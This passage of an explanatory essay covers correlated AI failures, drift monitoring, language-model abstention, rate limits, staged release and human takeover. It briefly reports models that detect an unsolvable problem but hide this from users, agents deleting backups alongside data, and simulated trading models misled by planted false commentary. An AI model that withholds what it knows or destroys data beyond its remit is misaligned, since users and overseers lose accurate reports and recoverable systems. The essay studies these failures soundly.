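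These patients weren't sent to hospital by a machine error, but staff and beds run out in the same way whatever the cause. A shared fault can also hit many hospitals at once, so patients can't simply go to the next one. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected interrupted services at 759 hospitals during the CrowdStrike failure. More than half of those services were nonclinical or impossible to classify, and the researchers measured lost connections, not harm to patients.

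Courts have limited capacity too. For years the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, relying on an accounting program called Horizon that could show money missing when none was. The convictions came one at a time, but they all became doubtful at once in 2019, when the High Court found Horizon unreliable. According to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*, the courts had quashed fewer than 100 convictions by the time Parliament took up the matter in 2024.

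The UK government argued that the scale of the injustice called for a law to quash every conviction that met certain conditions, without individual applications. It also said that the courts had dealt quickly with the cases before them, which suggests that many of the convictions had never reached an appeal court. The Institute for Government reports that the responsible minister accepted that the law would probably clear some guilty people. Horizon was ordinary software, but a machine-learning system that produced evidence for thousands of trials could leave the courts with the same choice between reviewing convictions individually, which is slow, and quashing them together, which risks clearing guilty people.

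Insurers have a direct reason to care whether errors coincide, because independent losses add up to a fairly predictable total each year, while a shared fault can bring every claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee that insurance traditionally relies on uncorrelated risks, and that widespread AI losses would be hard to price (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He has also said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from one upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes widespread ones. Its concern is that incidents unfold faster than people respond and that errors repeat across transactions, which is much the same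 as the scaling argument.

### Average against worst case

Even so, the model's lower everyday error rate may outweigh its rare large failures. If the office's rules changed only once in five years, the failure could last 137 working days before the model did worse than people overall. Waymo is a stronger case, since it reports 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect of human drivers. Its fleet has about 4,500 cars, so nearly one in five would have to injure someone in a single shared failure to cancel that benefit.

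This objection challenges the conclusion, but none of the three premises, on the grounds that a good average can justify deploying a system even where conditions change. I think it succeeds in many cases, provided that the average includes the failures, but a short record may not include any. If changes arrive at random, once every five years on average, a two-year trial has a 67 per cent chance of containing none, and the office would then record an error rate of 2 per cent.

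An average gain is also only useful to an organisation that survives its worst year. Suppose a trading program earns a firm $1 million a year more than human traders would, but loses $10 million once every 20 years. On average, the firm gains $500,000 a year. A large bank should use the program, but a firm with $5 million in capital could go bankrupt if the loss came before it had earned enough to cover it.

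Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a rough formula that separates the two situations:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope.

The symbols stand for interaction rather than exact arithmetic. The office's appeals team is part of its ability to cope, and a large enough backlog uses up that ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that in many settings a system can be reliable enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. They make an exception for disasters that would permanently limit humanity's future, which allow no second attempt. Since no real system is perfectly reliable, they recommend continuing to cut the chance of failure, tenfold at a time.

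The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. An office that can refund wrong decisions and clear its backlog should compare its options by their average results, including the harm from waiting. The worst case deserves much more weight where a failure would kill people or destroy the institution. This holds for human decisions too, since people can also make irreversible mistakes.

### Procedures that absorb errors

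Another objection is that no machine acts alone. Lewis (2018) makes this objection in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Lewis argues that critics overlook how armed forces use weapons. Commanders plan operations and set rules for opening fire, lawyers review new weapons, engineers test them, and analysts study what went wrong. In this sense there is "no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". Lewis would judge a machine ethically by whether it poses less risk to civilians than a soldier would in the same setting.

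Lewis supports the argument with the war in Afghanistan, where the international force reduced the civilian casualties it caused by changing its guidance, planning and training. Troops could prepare more of each decision in advance, so they had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Commanders could make similar changes to compensate for a machine's known weakness. The objection mainly concerns the premise about speed, because a procedure can prevent or limit the harm from a wrong decision. It also has some force against the premise about copies, since one new rule can protect against the same fault in every weapon.

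But procedures need time to work. The analysts in Afghanistan examined several hundred incidents, and the force then corrected a shortcoming that had survived four earlier versions of its guidance. This kind of review suits mistakes that people make one by one over months, but a fast system could repeat its mistake many times before the first review. Lewis concedes that communication failures, which usually sort themselves out as people keep talking, may not do so when an autonomous system has little time or opportunity to communicate.

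A change in conditions can also cause both the machine and the procedures to fail. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, because its computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the army had prepared the Patriots for heavy missile attacks. But in the first 30 days of the war they faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

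If there were fewer real missiles, a larger share of the alarms would be false, as happens in medical screening when an illness becomes rarer. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms. These would hardly matter among 900 real missiles, but among nine they would be nearly a third of all alarms.

Other safeguards failed in the same incident. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly did not get through. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot crew approved the computer's recommendation to fire at what turned out to be a US Navy jet, although they had information showing that it wasn't a missile. Lewis cites this case as an example of overconfidence.

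The army has since required crews to engage aircraft manually, which supports the view that institutions learn. But the new rule might not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and crews still typically engage those missiles in automatic mode.

Safeguards that work only in familiar conditions can weaken the case for the model. Suppose reviewers at the office catch 90 per cent of errors on ordinary days but none of those made after the change, because they rely on the same outdated rules. The people's total falls to 5,400, and the model's total matches it after about seven days instead of 30. The model's advantage was in ordinary errors, and the reviewers have removed most of them.

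### Models that adapt better than people

The premise that models are fragile may also become outdated. The best models already learn the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than most people need. If a better model's error rate at the office rose only to 10 per cent after the change, it could keep failing for 106 days before it did worse than the people. A model that detected the new law and looked it up might not fail at all.

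With better adaptation, the premise about copies would still hold, and may hold more strongly. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to a gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared the rest. The remaining choices were correlated across models, more strongly between models that scored higher on general tests. Averaging any number of such models would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's choices. The trend with test scores is based on 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so it is less certain than if the 21 observations were independent.

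Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received sound information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of trading grew. In another version, every copy received commentary each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only models traded, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, less often than it would have by guessing.

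The result partly reflects the design, since the commentary was unanimous and included instructions to trade on the lower value. The simulation also had no human traders for comparison, and real traders sold shares too on the false report of explosions at the White House. Still, the result shows a weakness that adaptability alone won't fix. A model that responds quickly to new information will respond just as quickly to false information, and if every copy receives it, they may all move in the wrong direction together.

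## Detecting that conditions have changed

In the office example, the model made fewer errors over the year than people did when it failed for five days, but far more when it failed for 60. An operator who notices a change sooner can shorten the failure, and incoming data is usually the quickest evidence to collect.

### Comparing new data with old

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of cases differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as an applicant's age. For every age *x*, the operator works out the share of training cases at or below that age, *F*_old(*x*), and the same share among the new cases, *F*_new(*x*). The result is the largest gap between the two:

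*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|.

Suppose 40 per cent of the training applicants were 35 or younger, 55 per cent of this week's are, and the gap is smaller at every other age cutoff. Then *D*, the largest gap, is 0.15. With a very large training set and *n* new cases, *D* exceeds about 1.36/√*n* by chance alone only 5 per cent of the time. That limit is 0.19 for 50 applicants and 0.14 for 100, so the same gap triggers an alarm with 100 applicants but not with 50.

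Images contain too many pixel values to test one by one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of condensing them before testing, using small images altered by rotation, noise and other changes. Testing the model's output probabilities worked best overall. It detected 47 per cent of the changes with 100 new images, 70 per cent with 1,000 and 79 per cent with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82 per cent of the large changes but only 14 per cent of the small ones.

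### False alarms and missed changes

The more features a monitor tests each day, the more often it gives false alarms. If it tests 14 independent features at the 5 per cent level, it will give at least one false alarm on 51 per cent of days. Dividing the 5 per cent by 14, known as a Bonferroni correction, reduces this to about 5 per cent of days. But the limit for 100 applicants then rises from 0.14 to 0.18, so the monitor misses the gap of 0.15.

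Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset about people's incomes. One method, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each. When nothing had changed, it still gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on none with 300. Singh then gradually raised people's ages. With 200 records a day, the results were:

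| | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Five-year shift: days with an alarm | 40% | 30% |
| Five-year shift: days until first alarm | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Twenty-year shift: days with an alarm | 84% | 90% |
| Twenty-year shift: days until first alarm | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave almost no false alarms but detected none of the shifts. The false alarm rates may be too low, because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of even one feature at the 5 per cent level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, not 0.2.

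A monitor can add up small deviations over time, a method called CUSUM. Suppose a system normally makes 10 errors a day. Each day the operator subtracts 12 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. Days with 14, 13, 15 and 14 errors bring the total to 2, 3, 6 and 8. An alarm set at 8 goes off on the fourth day, although no single day stood out. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce false alarms, but at this pace the alarm would go off about two days later.

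*KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on models that predict patients' risks. The monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial changes, after about 3,000 patients on average, and gave 27 false alarms, so about 40 per cent of its alarms were false. Every run contained a change. Real changes are rarer, so a larger share of a hospital's alarms would be false, as in screening for a rare illness. In a smaller trial of six runs, the strictest setting removed the false alarms, but its average delay was about four times that of the loosest setting.

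### Harmless changes

Many real changes don't affect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their test for changes detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a change in the recorded values of one blood test in mid-2023. Researchers then ran the model on later data with and without corrected values. The change apparently mattered little because the model gave that test little weight, but the same change in a more heavily weighted measurement could have altered patients' scores.

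In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then replayed records from 2019 and 2020 as if live. Each day they tested the latest 14 days of data for shifts, without using patient outcomes. In separate comparisons of older records, they detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, but they did detect one when another hospital changed how often it ordered a different heart test. After that change, the model ranked patients with nervous system diseases much less accurately. They also detected a shift in April 2020, but not over the pandemic as a whole.

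This was still a simulation on past data. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, only a few recent reports describe monitoring in actual operation. Hospitals also have to decide who is responsible for monitoring, a problem that the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* names in its title.

### When outcomes take 30 days

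Directly tracking accuracy avoids alarms about harmless changes, but the operator has to wait for the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The hospital discharges 100 patients a day, and the model is wrong on 10 per cent of them. On day 1, the local home-nursing service closes, and more patients start coming back.

The patients' records look the same as before, so a test of the incoming data finds no change. If a patient whom the model rated safe returns on day 3, the hospital learns immediately that the prediction was wrong. It can therefore compare the number of patients who return within three days with the usual number, which may give an early warning. But it can't yet confirm that any "safe" prediction was right, or that any prediction of a return was wrong, because a patient who is still at home may come back on day 29.

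The first complete outcomes arrive on day 31. Suppose the hospital wants a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing the rise.

| New error rate | Outcomes needed | Day the test is ready | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 31 | 310 |
| 15% | 360 | 34 | 170 |
| 12% | 2,070 | 51 | 102 |

For a large rise, nearly all the extra errors come from the 30-day wait, and a better test would hardly reduce them.

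If the hospital repeated the test every day, false alarms would multiply. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test for continuous use. The test raises an alarm when the running error rate exceeds the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance, and it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

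People can find errors sooner when the right answer already exists, as it does for a benefit claim, than when it depends on the future, such as whether a patient will return next month. An office that has experts recheck 20 claims a day will have 100 answers in five days, enough to notice the error rate doubling from 10 to 20 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the cases that look least like the training data. In their experiments, labelling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 cases this way gave a good idea of the new accuracy.

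### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to tell harmful changes from harmless ones before any outcomes arrive. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. The builder trains a model whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of one fixed setting, so that it can produce many versions that all fit the training data.
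2. On batches of familiar cases, the builder records how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the main model.
3. In use, the monitor measures the same disagreement on new cases and gives an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 95 per cent of the familiar batches.

If the versions agree on familiar cases but not on new ones, the training data probably don't determine the answers to the new ones. The versions should still agree after a harmless change. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the change, the method detects harmful changes and doesn't flag harmless ones. They also tested it on images and hospital records.

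In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's current accuracy by reproducing the observed change in old cases whose outcomes are known. They separate changes in the population from faults in the data, because the two can look alike. If patients' average weight appears to have doubled, for instance, a clinic may have started entering pounds instead of kilograms. Distinguishing the two generally improved the estimates, though the faults in these experiments were simulated.

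None of these methods can detect a change that affects only the right answers. Suppose a new law changes who qualifies for a benefit but the same people keep applying. An alarm that depends only on the applications and the model's answers is as likely to go off as before. If its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, it will detect the new law 5 per cent of the time, by chance. The versions in D3M would all agree on the outdated answer. An office can learn about a new law without statistics if someone who knows which laws the model depends on checks whether they have changed.

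### Declining unfamiliar cases

An operator can also set a system to decline individual cases that look unfamiliar and pass them to a fallback. This can work on the first unusual case, without waiting for a batch.

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a program that identified insects from streams. It was about 90 per cent accurate on the 54 kinds it had learned, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, the program would have rejected 20 per cent of the familiar insects and accepted 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. In a sample of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar insects, it would wrongly set aside 180 familiar ones and misname 20 unfamiliar ones.

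A neural network's highest raw score can indicate how familiar an input is. The bicycle that the star-and-moon network classified as a star had scores of 5 and 1. A real star might get 15 and 11, which gives the same probability, but the bicycle's lower top score would suggest that it is unfamiliar.

Dietterich argues that these networks detect missing familiar features rather than new ones. An elephant with wings still has all the features the network uses to recognize an elephant, so the network doesn't detect the wings. An ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree may register as unfamiliar because some of those features are hidden. In the tests he reviews, an unfamiliar picture got a lower score than a familiar one between 73 and 91 per cent of the time. He expects broad pretraining to help, because a network that has learned more features can represent more of what is new.

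### Whether language models know when to decline

A language model can decline to answer by saying so, but the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing never lowers the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model that declining earns *t* points. A model that is right with probability *p* should then answer only if *p* is greater than *t*.

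Four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were tested this way on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often as *t* rose, but they still answered too many questions. When *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

A simple procedure helped. The model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, without any stated reward for declining, the published scores imply these results:

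| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Two answers compared | 42% | 14% | 44% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds, but the model also lost some right answers, and someone else would have to handle nearly half of the questions.

Models can decline questions because of a prompt's wording rather than the stakes, so declining often is not evidence of good judgement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small, openly available models. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them much more cautious, but it lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

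A model may still contain the information it needs to judge when to decline a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B closely tracked its error rate, but the model declined on its own only when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to tell the user.

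Two other studies tested models on questions with no correct answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option in 38 per cent of cases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some with missing details or false premises. Two models trained to reason declined to answer 24 per cent less often on average than the versions without that training.

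Newer models are much better at this, at least for factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy. It got 79 per cent right, which implies that it answered about 12 per cent wrongly, more than half of the 21 per cent it didn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4 per cent of the questions they didn't get right.

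These questions have settled answers, so the scores may not carry over to changed conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues included questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, and more accurate models tended to be worse at declining to answer them. A model that has learned the old answer well has little to indicate that it is out of date.

### Retraining on new data

Once an operator has noticed a change, retraining on recent cases can repair the model, provided that those cases include correct answers from the new conditions. In the closed nursing service example, the hospital knows by day 40 what happened to patients discharged in the first ten days after the closure, but not to those discharged later. If it retrains on the latest 60 days of known outcomes, five sixths of the cases still reflect the old conditions. If it discards the old cases, only 1,000 remain, which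 may be too few.

Subasri and colleagues found that retraining when a test detected a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and that using the previous 60 days of data gave the best results. Training for longer made the model fit the recent cases too closely and lose what it had learned from older ones. They report that retraining raised the model's score during the pandemic by 0.44, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining probably helped, but that figure seems too large. It would mean the original model scored at most 0.56, when it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main groups of patients.

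A repair can also treat the wrong problem. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites evidence that adjusting a model's probabilities can make them less accurate when a change in the inputs is mistaken for a change in how common a disease is. Suppose a new scanner produces brighter images, and the model flags twice as many patients. An operator who concludes that the disease has become more common will raise every patient's estimated risk, which makes the false alarms worse. Data faults, such as weights recorded in pounds instead of kilograms, need a different repair, because a model retrained on the faulty data will fail as soon as the clinic goes back to kilograms.

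### Decisions that distort the data

A system's own decisions can also affect which outcomes the operator sees. Suppose a bank lends only to people whom its model gives at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. The model gives one group of 1,000 applicants an 85 per cent chance, although 95 per cent of them would repay. The bank rejects them all and never learns that it was wrong, so retraining can't correct the error. If the bank approved 100 of them at random, it would lose money on about five loans, but about 95 would be repaid, and the next model could learn from the results.

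The sepsis alerts mentioned earlier, which prevent the illness they predict, can also mislead retraining. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain symptom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and a model's alerts lead doctors to treat them early, preventing 30 of those cases. The hospital's records then show sepsis in only 10 per cent of patients with the symptom. A model retrained on these records may stop giving alerts for it, in which case 40 of the next 100 patients would develop sepsis. Recording who received early treatment would help, but if nearly everyone with the symptom is treated early, the hospital can't tell from its records what would have happened otherwise. It can't easily copy the bank's solution, because that would mean withholding warnings from some patients at random.

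## Limiting speed and reach, and keeping people able to take over

Monitoring misses some changes, so an operator also needs measures that limit the harm from unnoticed failures. Most common measures reduce one of the quantities in the earlier harm formula, and a spending cap limits the total.

| Measure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Decisions per hour |
| Spending cap | Total loss, at any speed |
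| Circuit breaker | Correction time |
| Staged release | Number of people a new version reaches |
| Ability to undo actions | Harm per error |
| Unlike systems | Share of cases that one fault affects |

### Rate limits and spending caps

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds of $50 each, and a fault makes it start approving every request at 5 p.m. on a Friday. If a rate limit holds it to 100 refunds an hour, it can pay out $320,000 before staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. If it needs a person's approval after every $5,000, it stops after 100 refunds, however fast it works and even if nobody is checking on it. A rate limit only slows the loss, so the operator still has to check often.

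Limiting each copy separately is not enough, because a shared fault can push every copy to its limit. With a limit of $5,000 each, 200 copies can lose $1 million. The limit must also be able to stop the system, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do.

Low caps delay valid claims. If a batch of faulty kettles brings in $15,000 of valid claims on a Saturday, most of the customers will wait until Monday. A cap of $20,000 would prevent that delay, but it would quadruple the amount a machine error could cost.

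### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, so nobody has to understand the failure first. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, pause again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. They paused trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. FESE (2021), the trade body for European exchanges, told regulators that its members' circuit breakers worked well at the start of the pandemic, though those members have an interest in that conclusion.

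A threshold can also change how people behave. In January 2016, China began pausing stock trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closing it for the day at 7 per cent. Traders apparently rushed to sell before the market shut, and it closed early on two of the first four days. The regulator then dropped the scheme.

Circuit breakers suit markets because prices update constantly and most people can wait 15 minutes to trade. Hospitals have no comparable measurement to show when a model that predicts risk is failing, since wrong scores look like right ones. A hospital could switch off its sepsis alerts whenever their number doubled, but the number might have doubled because twice as many patients had sepsis.

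### Staged release

Many operators release a new version to a small share of users first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service makes one decision a day for each of a million users, and a fault in the new version makes 2 per cent of its decisions wrong. If staff take a day to catch the fault, a release to 1 per cent of users causes 200 wrong decisions, and a release to everyone causes 20,000.

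The hundredfold difference assumes that staff take equally long to catch the fault in both cases. A full release produces complaints faster, so staff may catch it sooner.

| When staff stop the release | Wrong decisions, 1% of users | Wrong decisions, all users |
|---|---|---|
| After one day | 200 | 20,000 |
| At the 200th wrong decision | 200 | 200 |
| Four hours after the 200th | 233 | 3,533 |

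A full release would make 200 wrong decisions in about 14 minutes. Staging helps because it takes hours or days for errors to show and for people to act on them. If staff could stop the full release at that 14-minute point, staging would have no benefit.

A small first stage can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of the first 10,000 users will encounter it. The chance may be even lower if the company tries new versions on its own staff, who are unlikely to include many unusual cases.

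Staging tests a new version under the conditions at the time of its rollout. It does not protect against later changes in the world, because by then every copy runs the version that passed. If a law changes in November, a version that cleared its last stage in June can immediately start making 20,000 errors a day. Going back to the previous version would not help, because it is also out of date. Some changes, such as the spread of a new disease, reach one region before another, so an operator who compares regions may get a warning in time to protect the rest.

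### Undoing actions

An error does less harm if it can be reversed, provided somebody notices it in time. Operators can add a delay so that a person has time to cancel a mistake. For example, a bank can hold payments for 24 hours, and a computer can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days before erasing them. Saved copies have to be out of the system's reach, because agents have deleted backups along with the original data.

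A delay is harmless for most refunds but not for a patient who needs antibiotics within the hour. Reversing an action can also move a loss to someone else. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from earlier levels. This helped people who had sold for almost nothing, but a trader who had bought those shares and already sold them on would have had to buy replacements.

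### Unlike systems

Dietterich recommends building AI systems from several diverse models, in case one of them contains a critical error. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second language model may add little protection. A check that uses different information is likely to add more.

In the pharmacy example, the supplier changed its labels but not its tablets. A second model would probably misread the new labels too. A simple rule could instead compare the number of tablets with the patient's last supply of the same product, without using the label. It would flag a patient who received twice as many as before, but it would miss errors for new patients, who have no earlier supply.

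Two systems can also each decide every case, with people settling the disagreements. Suppose the office with 2,000 cases a day uses two systems that each get 2 per cent of yes-or-no cases wrong, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 78 cases a day and will both be wrong on fewer than one, compared with 40 errors a day from either system alone. But if a new law makes both systems wrong in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer and people won't review those cases.

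### Bainbridge on operators who seldom operate

When an automated system fails, the usual fallback is a person. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to weaken this fallback while making people depend on it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators watched a computer and took over when something went wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody planned as a job.

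Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching the process, that operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. A takeover also demands more skill than normal operation, because it usually happens when something is already wrong.

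The person taking over also lacks a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture. Someone who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

Telling operators to watch more carefully does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

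She also worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills to run a plant by hand. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day had once done that work, and the new systems were "riding on their skills".

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training also has to teach general strategies. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

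For people to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. The operator therefore gives up some of the speed they bought the computer for.

Taking over is hardest when the process keeps moving while the person catches up, as in a plant or an aircraft. A clerk who takes over a benefit claim may have forgotten the rules, but can spend an hour reading the file without the claim getting worse.

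### The Patriot missile system

The two Patriot shootings of 2003 fit Bainbridge's account closely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, much of that time at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

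Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the computer was more likely to confuse one object with another. The army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but it came to trust the system after using Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991. The army then cut the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper.

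The US Navy F-18 was shot down even though commanders had added a safeguard after the loss of the British Tornado. They kept the launchers on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode but would not fire before someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the jet instead.

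In some accounts, the crew approved the computer's recommendation, but according to Hawley, nobody knowingly decided to fire. The standby order added a step, but it worked only if the officer remembered what the computer would do next. The general who asked for an investigation described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also describes crews who have learned only rote drills as brittle in the same sense as the software, which suggests that people don't always cope better with change than software does. The army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. In later tests, crews still made such mistakes when events departed from the script.

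After the second shooting, the US Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more mistaken shootings in that war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order largely removed the protection the batteries were there to provide, though by luck no more missiles came.

### Doctors who use AI

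A recent study in medicine also suggests that people can lose skills within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall.

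Over-reliance is easier to test directly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were not an independent check on the ratings.

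### When every copy stops

Even skilled people can take over only as many cases as they have time for. The office with 2,000 cases a day would need 100 people if each decided 20 a day. Suppose it has kept 15 people and has to switch its model off for ten working days. They would decide 3,000 of the 20,000 cases that arrive, leaving a backlog of 17,000.

The office can plan for this by identifying urgent cases beforehand. If one case in ten cannot wait, the 200 urgent cases a day need ten people, so the 15 people can handle them. A fallback therefore doesn't have to match the system's full capacity, as long as the rest of the work can wait. Waymo's remote staff could not make requests wait in this way during the San Francisco blackout, because every car that sent a help request was already stopped in the road.

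The office could keep its staff in practice by sending them a random 5 per cent of ordinary cases. That would take up five people's working day, but it would give the office new decisions to compare with the model's. The plan fails if ten offices all count on hiring the same temporary staff and their models stop in the same week.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Researchers who studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid called them high-reliability organisations and looked for shared habits, which Dietterich summarises. These organisations investigate near misses and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for an odd event before settling on one. A small group always knows the current state of operations, teams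 practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

Dietterich wants people and AI systems to meet this standard together. An AI system should monitor its own behaviour, its surroundings and the people around it for anomalies, and identify which person to ask about a given problem. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same body of research to AI agents.

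Dietterich also argues against deploying AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers could cope with that many false alarms if they had time to check each one, but Dietterich objects to putting the same technology in body cameras because an officer facing someone who may be armed would not have that time.

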